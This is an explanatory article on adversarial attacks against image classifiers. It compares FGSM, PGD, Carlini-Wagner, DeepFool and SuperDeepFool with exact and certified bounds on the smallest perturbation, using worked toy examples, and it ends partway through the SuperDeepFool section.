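# First-order, higher-order and exact attacks: how close each comes to the smallest adversarial perturbation, and at what cost

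## The smallest adversarial perturbation and the gradient attacks that look for it

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

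The smallest adversarial perturbation of an input is called its minimum perturbation, and its size is a natural measure of how robust the classifier is at that input. An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial perturbations. Most attacks follow the gradient, the list of slopes showing how a score changes as each input value changes, because finding a neural network's gradient takes little computation. The perturbation these attacks find may not be the smallest. Since about 2014, researchers have been measuring how much larger it is than the minimum, and whether searches that use more computation get closer.

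Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers, and it assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and weights. Three image datasets recur: MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. Most networks then apply a softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one without changing their order. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the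 margin is zero.

Take a toy classifier with two input values and two classes:

cat = 2x₁ + 3x₂

dog = 2.1 − x₁ − x₂

The input (0.5, 0.5) is a cat with logits 2.5 and 1.1, so its margin is 1.4. The margin at any input (x₁, x₂) is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.1, so the decision boundary is a straight line. The distance from the cat to that line depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change.

| Norm | What it measures | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Size |
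|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | Sum of the absolute changes | (0, −0.35) | 0.35 |
| ℓ₂ | Ordinary straight-line length | (−0.168, −0.224) | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one value | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.20 |

Each size is the margin, 1.4, divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can fall per unit of perturbation in that norm. The margin's gradient is (3, 4). Under ℓ₁, the smallest perturbation changes only the steeper coordinate, which gives 1.4/4. Under ℓ₂, it moves directly against the gradient, whose length is 5, which gives 1.4/5. Under ℓ∞, changing both coordinates by the same amount counts no more than changing one, so the slopes add up and the result is 1.4/7. A perturbation size therefore means little without its norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat such norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look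 to a person, but concede that none is perfect. Some attacks use another measure, ℓ₀, which counts how many values have changed.

### The minimum-norm problem and its two bounds

For a change δ to an input x with d values, the problem reads:

minimise ‖δ‖

subject to: the classifier's answer at x + δ is wrong, and x + δ lies in [0, 1]ᵈ

The second condition keeps the altered input a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem has no closed-form solution for a neural network. It is also NP-hard for the common networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

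If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.31 that changes the classifier's answer, the smallest adversarial perturbation has size at most 0.31. Every successful attack gives an upper bound like this, which anyone can check by running the classifier once on the perturbed input. The bound doesn't show whether a perturbation of size 0.1 would also have worked, and a failed attack gives no bound.

A certificate is a proof that no change up to some radius alters the answer, so that radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. In the toy example, the margin is 1.4 and cannot fall faster than 5 per unit of ℓ₂ distance, so a change of size 0.27 can reduce it by at most 1.35 and cannot alter the answer. For real networks, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes computing a provable lower bound on the margin within a given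 radius, then using binary search to find the largest radius at which that bound is still positive.

Such proofs use conservative approximations, so their lower bounds can be far below the true minimum. In an experiment on ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found certified lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from a gradient attack, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples. The true minimum lay between the two bounds, but the gap alone could not show whether the proof or the attack was inaccurate. Settling that requires an exact solver, which narrows the gap until the bounds almost meet. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues stopped their solver when the bounds were within 0.001 of each other.

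Papers on verification also use "upper bound" in another sense. They fix the radius and look for the lowest margin inside it, so an attack gives an upper bound on that margin, in units of score rather than distance. *E-Globe* (2026) reports such bounds for 100 CIFAR-10 images. The gradient attack took 0.002 seconds on average, but its bounds often missed the optimum by more than 0.2, against less than 0.005 for a constrained non-linear solver. The gap is evidence that gradient attacks miss lower margins within the radius, but converting it into a perturbation size requires knowing how steep the margin is.

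### Fixed budgets, minimum norms and queries

Attacks either look for the worst error within a maximum perturbation size ε (fixed-budget attacks) or look for the smallest perturbation that causes any error (minimum-norm attacks). Papers usually report a success rate at one ε, such as 8/255 under ℓ∞, for fixed-budget attacks and a mean or median perturbation size for minimum-norm attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that these figures do not allow a direct comparison between the two families.

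Both kinds of result fit on a robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs still classified correctly against the size of change allowed. A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve in one run per input, since each input stops counting as correctly classified at the size found for it. A fixed-budget attack yields one point. It can serve as a minimum-norm attack if it is repeated at different values of ε and the smallest that succeeds is kept, but each value requires a separate run. Failure at some ε also does not prove that no adversarial perturbation of that size exists, so one unlucky run can lead the search to needlessly large values.

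An attack's computation is usually measured in queries, where a query is one forward pass (computing the logits) or one backward pass (computing a gradient) through the network. Counting steps would be misleading because many attacks make two queries per step, while others restart several times or tune one of their own settings as they run. Cinà and colleagues also found library versions of one attack that ran two backward passes where one was enough. They allowed every attack 2,000 queries per input, or about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

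### FGSM and projected gradient descent

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It works on the loss L, the quantity that training drives down, which is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. For a small change δ the loss is roughly L(x) + ∇L · δ, where ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. If no value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

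x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attack needs only one forward and one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues also use the linear estimate to explain why the attack works. In their view, an image has so many pixels that many tiny changes, all pushing the output in the same direction, add up to a large change in the output. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack made one network without adversarial training misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

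For logistic regression, where the score is linear, FGSM finds the most damaging change within ε. In the toy example it lowers both values equally and meets the boundary at ε = 0.2, the true ℓ∞ minimum. A deep network's slope changes as the input moves, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one further on. Trying many values of ε helps only a little, because it searches a single straight line from the input. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal perturbations.

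Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, it clips each value to stay within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. FGSM is the single-step case with α = ε. PGD is a fixed-budget attack. Users commonly start it from several random points within the budget and keep the best result.

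Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the strongest early claim for this method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had almost the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". They allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from restarting one method many times, so it doesn't show what a different kind of search would have found. The experiment also measured the loss reached within a fixed budget, not the size of the smallest perturbation.

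### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went after the minimum-norm problem itself. The awkward part is the requirement that the answer be wrong, which is a yes-or-no condition and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty, an approach that an earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues had also taken:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − logit of the target class, 0 )

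The penalty g shrinks as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. For an untargeted attack, one can use the margin in place of the bracketed difference, or run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation. A change of variables keeps pixel values within their limits. Instead of δ, the attack adjusts a number wᵢ for each pixel and sets the new brightness to ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. The final version in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* can also require the target class's score to exceed the others by a set amount, but this amount is zero for the smallest perturbations.

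The result depends on the constant c, which sets the weight of the penalty for a correct classification relative to the distance. In the toy example, with c = 0.1, the objective is minimised by a change of length 0.25, which falls short of the boundary, so the attack fails. At c = 0.112 the best change reaches the boundary exactly, at the minimum length of 0.28, and in principle any larger c gives the same result. In a deep network, however, a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the penalty fastest, and the search settles on an error that is farther away than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works.

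The form of the penalty also affects the perturbation's size. They tried seven penalties on 1,000 MNIST cases. With the easiest target class and the tanh substitution, the logit difference gave an average ℓ₂ size of 1.94, against 2.46 for a penalty based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Some of the other penalties did much worse and often failed to find an adversarial example. All seven use the same first-order information, so the choice of penalty alone made the logit-difference perturbations about a fifth smaller than the cross-entropy ones.

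In their tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for each. This took 200,000 steps, or roughly 400,000 queries, for one input and one target class. Many of the steps were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. The full procedure uses about 200 times the query budget that Cinà and colleagues later allowed, so they had to shorten the attack to test it.

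### DeepFool

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, reaches small perturbations by a much shorter route. It starts from the distance between a point and a flat boundary. Suppose that the margin is linear, m(x) = w · x + b. To reach zero, a change r must satisfy w · r = −m(x). A change of a given length alters w · r most when it points along w, so the shortest change that does the job is

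r = −m(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |m(x)| / ‖w‖₂. In the toy example this is 1.4/5 = 0.28.

A network's margin is nonlinear, so DeepFool uses the margin's gradient at the current point, ∇m(x), in place of w. It takes the step that would reach the boundary if the margin were linear, which has length |m(x)| / ‖∇m(x)‖₂. It then computes a new gradient and repeats until the network's answer changes. The steps tend to end on the boundary itself, so DeepFool finally enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it. This is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, which needs only first derivatives, so DeepFool is a first-order attack.

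With more than two classes, the method computes this distance for every rival class and steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not be the runner-up's. For example, suppose the toy example has a third class, fox = 1.2x₁ + 3.6x₂ − 0.4. At (0.5, 0.5), fox is the runner-up, with a logit of 2.0 against dog's 1.1. But the difference between the cat and fox logits has a gradient of length 1, so the fox boundary is 0.5 away, while the dog boundary is still only 0.28 away. Comparing the classes takes a backward pass for each. For other norms, only the measure of the gradient's size changes in the formula. Under ℓ∞, the step length is |m(x)| / ‖∇m(x)‖₁ and every input value moves by the same amount.

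Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ₂ length and took 1.1 seconds to compute. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of penalty problems, reached 2.4% in more than 50 seconds, and FGSM reached 12% in 0.18 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which targets ℓ∞ and was run with a single ε for every image, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks under ℓ∞, FGSM's perturbations were still three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool is greedy, however, and they state that it is not guaranteed to converge to the smallest perturbation.

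### What costlier searches add

All four attacks see the network only through its values and slopes at the points they visit. Other searches pay for more information.

| Search | Information it uses | What one step costs |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Logits and gradients at the current point | Usually two queries; DeepFool needs a backward pass for each class it compares |
| Second-order | Also the Hessian (the table of second derivatives), or its product with a chosen direction | A few times the cost of a gradient for one product; a full Hessian needs one product per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image |
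| Quasi-Newton | Gradients at successive points, from which it estimates curvature | Two queries and some vector arithmetic, with further queries if it tries several step lengths |
| Over linear regions | The weights, and which ReLU units are on or off; within one such pattern the network is exactly linear | One convex optimisation problem per region, and a network can have enormously many regions |
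| Exact | The whole network, written as constraints that cover every on/off pattern | One solver call for each radius tried, which may run out of time |

Exact solvers typically pass these constraints to general-purpose tools for mixed-integer programming or satisfiability, as *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes. With enough time, they always reach a definite yes or no. For the last two rows, running time is a more useful measure than queries because most of the work happens outside the network.

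### Why an overestimate matters

If an attack returns larger perturbations than necessary, the classifier looks more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with their own methods and succeeded on every image, which showed that adversarial perturbations still existed and the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

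A common cause of such errors is gradient masking, in which the gradient that an attack computes is zero or misleading although the boundary is close. It can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on voting papers, found networks so confident that numerical rounding made their gradients exactly zero. A zero gradient gives PGD no direction to step in, and changing the loss function restored usable gradients.

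Smaller errors also distort comparisons. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM's adversarial examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM seemed to exaggerate the benefit of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. Training on oversized perturbations also seemed to do harm. Five extra rounds of training on FGSM's examples raised one MNIST network's error on clean images from 1% to 4.4%, while training on DeepFool's smaller perturbations lowered it to 0.8%. They attribute the increase to perturbations large enough to turn a 1 into something like a 7, so that the network learns from wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a gain in accuracy from FGSM training, though with a different training objective.

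A high robustness score can therefore result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues observe that the standard evaluation cannot distinguish the two. Evaluators now usually combine several attacks, as in the widely used AutoAttack package, and keep the best result for each input. This lowers the upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation but does not show how far that bound is from the true minimum.

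## Why following the gradient can miss the nearest boundary: two worked examples

A gradient attack estimates where the decision boundary lies by extending the margin's local slope in a straight line. The estimate can be wrong because the boundary curves, or because the slope changes abruptly at a point the attack never reaches. Two toy classifiers show how extra computation helps differently in each case. Both take two input values, and the input under attack is the origin. Distances are ℓ₂, and pixel limits do not apply.

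### A curved boundary

Let the first classifier's margin be

m(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂²

At the origin the margin is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so its linear approximation reaches zero at distance 1 along the x₁ axis. DeepFool steps to (1, 0), where the margin is zero, and stops. PGD started at the origin also stays on the axis, so it fails at every budget below 1.

The x₂ term has no effect on either attack because its slope is zero wherever x₂ = 0. But the boundary is the parabola x₁ = 1 − 2x₂², which bends back towards the origin on both sides. The squared distance from the origin to a point on it is

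(1 − 2x₂²)² + x₂² = 1 − 3x₂² + 4x₂⁴

This is smallest when x₂² = 3/8, which gives the two points (0.25, ±0.612) at distance 0.661. DeepFool's perturbation is therefore 51% longer than necessary, before its final 2% enlargement. Moving along the boundary from (1, 0) in either direction shortens the perturbation, so (1, 0) is not even a local minimum.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, note that the smallest perturbation always meets the boundary at a right angle. The perturbation to (1, 0) passes that test, so a second test is necessary, and it concerns curvature. Take any boundary point at distance d from the input, with the perturbation at a right angle to the boundary. Let κ be the boundary's curvature there, meaning one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle, and count it as positive if the boundary bends towards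 the input. At a small sideways distance t, the boundary's height above the input is about d − κt²/2, so the squared distance is

t² + (d − κt²/2)² ≈ d² + (1 − κd)t²

If κ is greater than 1/d, moving along the boundary reduces the distance to the input. A boundary point can therefore be a local minimum of that distance only if κ ≤ 1/d in every direction along the boundary. The point (1, 0) fails this condition because its curvature is 4 and 1/d is 1, while (0.25, 0.612) meets it with a curvature of 0.22 and 1/d of 1.51. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition in terms of the radius of curvature, which must exceed the distance if the boundary curves towards the input at its closest point. A ball around the input that grows until it first touches the boundary has radius d. If the boundary curved more tightly than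 the ball where they touch, part of it would already be inside the ball.

A quadratic model solves this example in one step because the margin is quadratic, so its gradient and Hessian at the origin describe it everywhere. At the nearest point, the perturbation (x₁, x₂) must be parallel to (1, 4x₂), which is perpendicular to the boundary. Unless x₂ is zero, x₁ must therefore be 1/4, and the boundary equation then gives x₂² = 3/8.

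Gradients alone can also lead to the nearest boundary points if the search starts off the axis. One method linearises the margin at the current point, moves to the point on that linear boundary nearest to the *original* input, and repeats. From a random start with x₂ = 0.1, the first four steps end at distances of 0.947, 0.723, 0.662 and 0.661 from the original input. Any start with x₂ ≠ 0 leads to one of the two nearest points. Second derivatives save a few steps here, but a first-order attack with a random start finds the same points.

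How often this matters depends on how curved real boundaries are. Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks and found the boundary almost flat in most directions. The few curved directions were largely the same from image to image. When they projected adversarial perturbations onto 200 of these shared directions, the projections had 60–64% of the original length, against 25% for random noise. Adversarial perturbations therefore lie disproportionately in the directions where a linear model is least accurate, so flatness in most directions does not ensure that the model is accurate for attacks.

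At every boundary point they examined, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. They used networks with smooth units and located the boundary with a constrained non-linear solver. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, perturbations of length 0.1 reduced accuracy to about 51%. At that distance the condition permits a curvature of up to 10, so even a sharply curved boundary can have its nearest point where the linear step lands. Adversarial training pushed the boundary further away, which lowers the curvature limit, but it also made the boundary flatter.

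### A kink in a ReLU network

The second classifier contains one ReLU unit:

m(x₁, x₂) = 3 − x₁ − 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.8)

The unit is off at the origin and switches on when x₂ exceeds 0.8. The margin is exactly linear on each side of the line x₂ = 0.8.

| Linear region | Margin | Gradient | Nearest error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ below 0.8 (unit off) | 3 − x₁ | (−1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
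| x₂ above 0.8 (unit on) | 11 − x₁ − 10x₂ | (−1, −10) | (0.109, 1.089) | 1.094 |

Following the gradient at the origin leads to (3, 0), almost three times as far away as the nearest error. Unlike the stopping point in the first example, (3, 0) is a true local minimum. The boundary near it is straight, so its curvature is zero and the point passes the curvature test. Moving up the boundary from there increases the distance from 3 to 3.105 at the kink, after which the distance falls towards 1.094.

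Second derivatives do not help. The margin's Hessian is zero at the origin and everywhere else off the kink, so a quadratic model is identical to the linear one. (The cross-entropy loss does have a non-zero Hessian, because the softmax is curved, but it carries no information about a unit that is switched off.) The same holds for ReLU networks in general. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of their decision boundaries is zero or undefined at every point. When researchers report a curvature for such a network, they are measuring how the slope changes over some finite distance.

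Only a search that goes beyond the local linear region can find the nearer error. Random starts are a crude way to do this. About 11% of the points within distance 1.2 of the origin lie above the kink, and PGD succeeds from those. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, a random point in a ball of radius 1.2 typically lies only about 0.02 from the centre along any given direction, so practically no ℓ₂ random start would cross a kink 0.8 away.

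Another remedy is to replace the ReLU with a smooth function while computing gradients. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) uses softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). Unlike the ReLU's slope, which is zero whenever the unit is off, softplus's slope is positive there and increases as the unit gets closer to switching on. In the example, using softplus would change the gradient at the origin from (−1, 0) to about (−1, −3.1), which points across the kink.

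Lee and Chandrakasan also counted how many units switch during an attack. For a small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and changed the result of 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. Smoothing both kinds of unit lowered one network's accuracy from 49.7% to 39.7% under FGSM, but only from 4.06% to 3.79% under PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it already accounts for most of the switches along its path. A real network has thousands of kinks, and a series of small ones behaves much like a smooth curve. The toy example is a hard case because it has one large kink with no sign of it beforehand, although exact solvers have found local minima in trained networks too.

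### Gradients that vanish or mislead

In both examples the attack had an accurate gradient. Gradient masking is a different problem, and it often comes from the loss function. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

∇L = −∇m / (1 + eᵐ)

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 changes neither its answers nor its minimum perturbations. But an input whose margin was 2 now has a margin of 20, and the factor in front of ∇m falls from about 0.12 to 0.000000002. FGSM and PGD can tolerate a small gradient because they keep only its signs or its direction, but rounding errors are a problem. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so once the margin exceeds about 17, the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1. Parts of the gradient then disappear, and the rest can point the wrong way.

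Lee and Chandrakasan found this problem in many ordinary networks trained without a penalty on large weights. PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.26%. When they attacked the images the network still classified correctly, this time targeting the second most likely class, accuracy fell to 0.10%. The ordinary attack had the same total number of starts, so the improvement did not come from extra attempts.

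Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how to rescale the logits to limit this damage. They assume a fixed worst-case rounding error and look for the scaling that makes the useful part of the gradient largest relative to that error. If the gap between the top two logits is too wide, the softmax saturates and the gradient vanishes, but scaling the logits down too far also shrinks the gradient. For two classes and a correctly classified input, their formula gives a best gap of about 1.28. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so they recompute it at every step.

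Their most striking result concerns a CIFAR-10 network trained with a defence based on neural level sets. A 100-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left 79.12% of images correctly classified. Changing only the loss lowered this to 40.12%, close to the 39.77% that AutoAttack reached with at least 4,900 steps. Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss gave 40.07%, so the rescaling was not essential.

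On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested under ℓ∞, the rescaled loss lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Rounding may not explain all of these smaller drops, because rescaling also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient. Rescaling also does not fix every failure, since one of the networks was still 47.05% accurate under the rescaled loss, compared with 39.76% under AutoAttack.

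The way a network is trained can also make its gradients hard to follow. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by having them sample a label and rewarding correct ones. On CIFAR-10, PGD left such a network 56% accurate, compared with 5% for the same design trained in the usual way. Other attacks removed nearly all of that advantage:

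| Attack | Usual training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD-CE (a PGD variant that adapts its step size) | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack (random search without gradients) | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The clearest evidence came from perturbations that Zou and colleagues computed on the ordinarily trained network and then applied to the one trained by reinforcement learning. These reduced the second network's accuracy to only 8.3%, which shows that it made errors PGD had failed to find.

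Zou and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that are both small and unstable. During the attack, successive gradients for the ordinary network pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, while those for the other network often opposed each other, at about −0.2. Instability is the more convincing explanation, because their ℓ₂ version of PGD divides each gradient by its length, so a small gradient does not shorten the steps. A better first-order method, APGD-CE, was enough to remove most of the apparent robustness, even though it follows gradients of the same cross-entropy loss.

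Evaluators often check for misleading gradients by running an attack that doesn't use them. If that attack finds more errors than PGD, something is wrong with the gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied this check to kernel methods and some small neural networks, using an attack that estimates slopes by evaluating the model at nearby points. PGD was the stronger attack on every model except one kernel classifier. That is reasonable evidence against misleading gradients in the other models, but it does not rule out local minima. The points used to estimate each slope were at most 0.001 apart, so this attack would miss the kink at 0.8 just as PGD does.

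### The choice of target class and step size

With more than two classes, an attack also has to choose which wrong class to aim for. The class with the second-highest logit may have a distant boundary, as the fox did in the earlier example. An untargeted attack tends to move towards whichever wrong class gains fastest at the starting point, even when no perturbation within the budget produces that class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) constructs two small cases in which PGD with two restarts succeeds only 75% and 25% of the time. Aiming at each wrong class in turn always succeeds in the first case. This uses no second derivatives, but covering every class takes more runs, which adds up to a lot of computation with ImageNet's thousand classes.

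The best loss also varies from network to network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable single choice on average, though cross-entropy did better on some networks. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin-based loss during a single run worked better still, lowering measured accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 percentage points on average.

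Even with a good loss, an attack can run out of steps. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, using steps of 0.01. In 40 such steps a pixel can move by at most 0.4, but a random start may put it 0.6 away from where it needs to be. Their results improved with both more steps and more starts:

| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
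| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Running an attack for too few steps can make one network look more robust than another when it isn't. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. After five PGD steps it was 7.11% accurate, while a network trained without the penalty was 0.12% accurate. After 100 steps the penalised network had also fallen below 0.1%, so the penalty had only made its errors take more steps to find.

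### The "universal" first-order adversary

These failures are relevant to the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that an attacker who uses only gradients will not reach a much higher loss than PGD. Later papers sometimes omit the restriction to gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes their argument as showing that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation within the budget. That much stronger claim would make searches that use more computation pointless.

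The original conjecture rested mainly on the similar losses that PGD reached from many random starts. Mądry and colleagues confirmed that these were separate maxima by showing that the loss dipped along the straight line between any two. As further support, they reported that networks trained to withstand PGD also withstood other attacks. On MNIST, for example, none of the other attacks they tried brought accuracy below PGD's 89.3%. But most of those attacks were also based on gradients, and several used only 40 steps and one start.

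An attack's restarts can all reach similar losses and still miss the worst case. In the ReLU example with a budget of 1.2, every PGD run that starts below the kink ends at (1.2, 0), with a margin of 1.8 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.15. The highest loss within the budget is 1.36, on the other side of the kink. If the input had 3,072 dimensions, even 100,000 random starts would almost certainly all end at 0.15, and a histogram of their losses would look like evidence that PGD had found the highest loss.

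The neural level sets network is more direct evidence against the conjecture. On that network, PGD on a different loss, still using only gradients, found errors for about half of the images where PGD on cross-entropy had found none. Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture on networks with ordinary or PGD-based training, where results for different losses usually differ by a few points. The conjecture may be roughly right for such networks but wrong for others.

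Even if PGD found the highest loss within a budget, that loss would not give the size of the smallest perturbation, because multiplying the logits by a constant changes the loss but does not move the boundary.

For a real example, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using adversarial examples of size 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other. At a budget of 0.1, PGD reached similar average losses on the two networks, 0.388 and 0.440, and left them with similar accuracies, 73% and 75%. At a budget of 0.2, the first network was 8% accurate and the second 68%. The losses at 0.1 gave little sign that many of the first network's boundaries lay between 0.1 and 0.2 from the input.

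## From DeepFool to SuperDeepFool: smaller perturbations from gradients alone

Several attacks published since 2018 find much smaller perturbations than DeepFool without computing second derivatives. They differ mainly in how they use the gradient once they reach the decision boundary.

The smallest adversarial perturbation must meet the decision boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool does not ensure this, because it stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Each step follows the gradient at its own starting point, so the sum of several steps can meet the boundary at a different angle.

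*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 networks for two faults. The first was overshoot. If a perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, shortening it at all restores the correct answer, but on a ResNet-18 network DeepFool's perturbations mostly kept working until they had lost about a tenth of their length. The second was failing to cross the boundary perpendicularly. In a perpendicular crossing, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point is 1. The cosine averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small early design, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, which is an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation ran almost along the boundary.

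### SuperDeepFool's projection step

SuperDeepFool adds a step that turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular. Let r be the current perturbation and w the margin's gradient at x + r. At the nearest boundary point, r and w lie along the same line, so projecting r onto w leaves it unchanged. The attack applies that projection:

r ← (r · w / ‖w‖₂²) w

This projection keeps the part of r that lies along the gradient and discards the part perpendicular to it. If x + r is on the boundary, the new point is the point nearest to x on the boundary's tangent plane at x + r. The projection multiplies the length of r by the cosine of the angle between r and w, so it shortens every perturbation that isn't already parallel to w.

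Repeating the projection alone isn't enough. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that it converges either to a perturbation parallel to the gradient or to zero, and neither has to be on the boundary. SuperDeepFool therefore alternates it with DeepFool:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the answer changes.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference between the new class's logit and the original class's.
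3. Project the whole perturbation, measured from the original input, onto that gradient.
4. If the network's answer is correct again, return to step 1 from the projected point. Otherwise stop.

A line search along the final perturbation then removes any overshoot.

The size of the perturbation depends on how often the attack projects. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone gave a median perturbation of 0.15 with 14 gradient computations. Projecting after every DeepFool step gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, and projecting three times after every step gave 0.14 with 26. Running DeepFool until it caused a misclassification before each projection gave 0.10 with 32. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

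### One projection on a curved boundary

The parabola from the previous section, with margin 1 − x₁ − 2x₂², shows the effect if we move the input from the origin to (0, 0.2).

| Step | Point reached | Margin | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.561, 0.649) | −0.403 | 0.718 |
| Projection | (0.223, 0.779) | −0.437 | 0.620 |
| Line search | (0.171, 0.644) | 0 | 0.476 |

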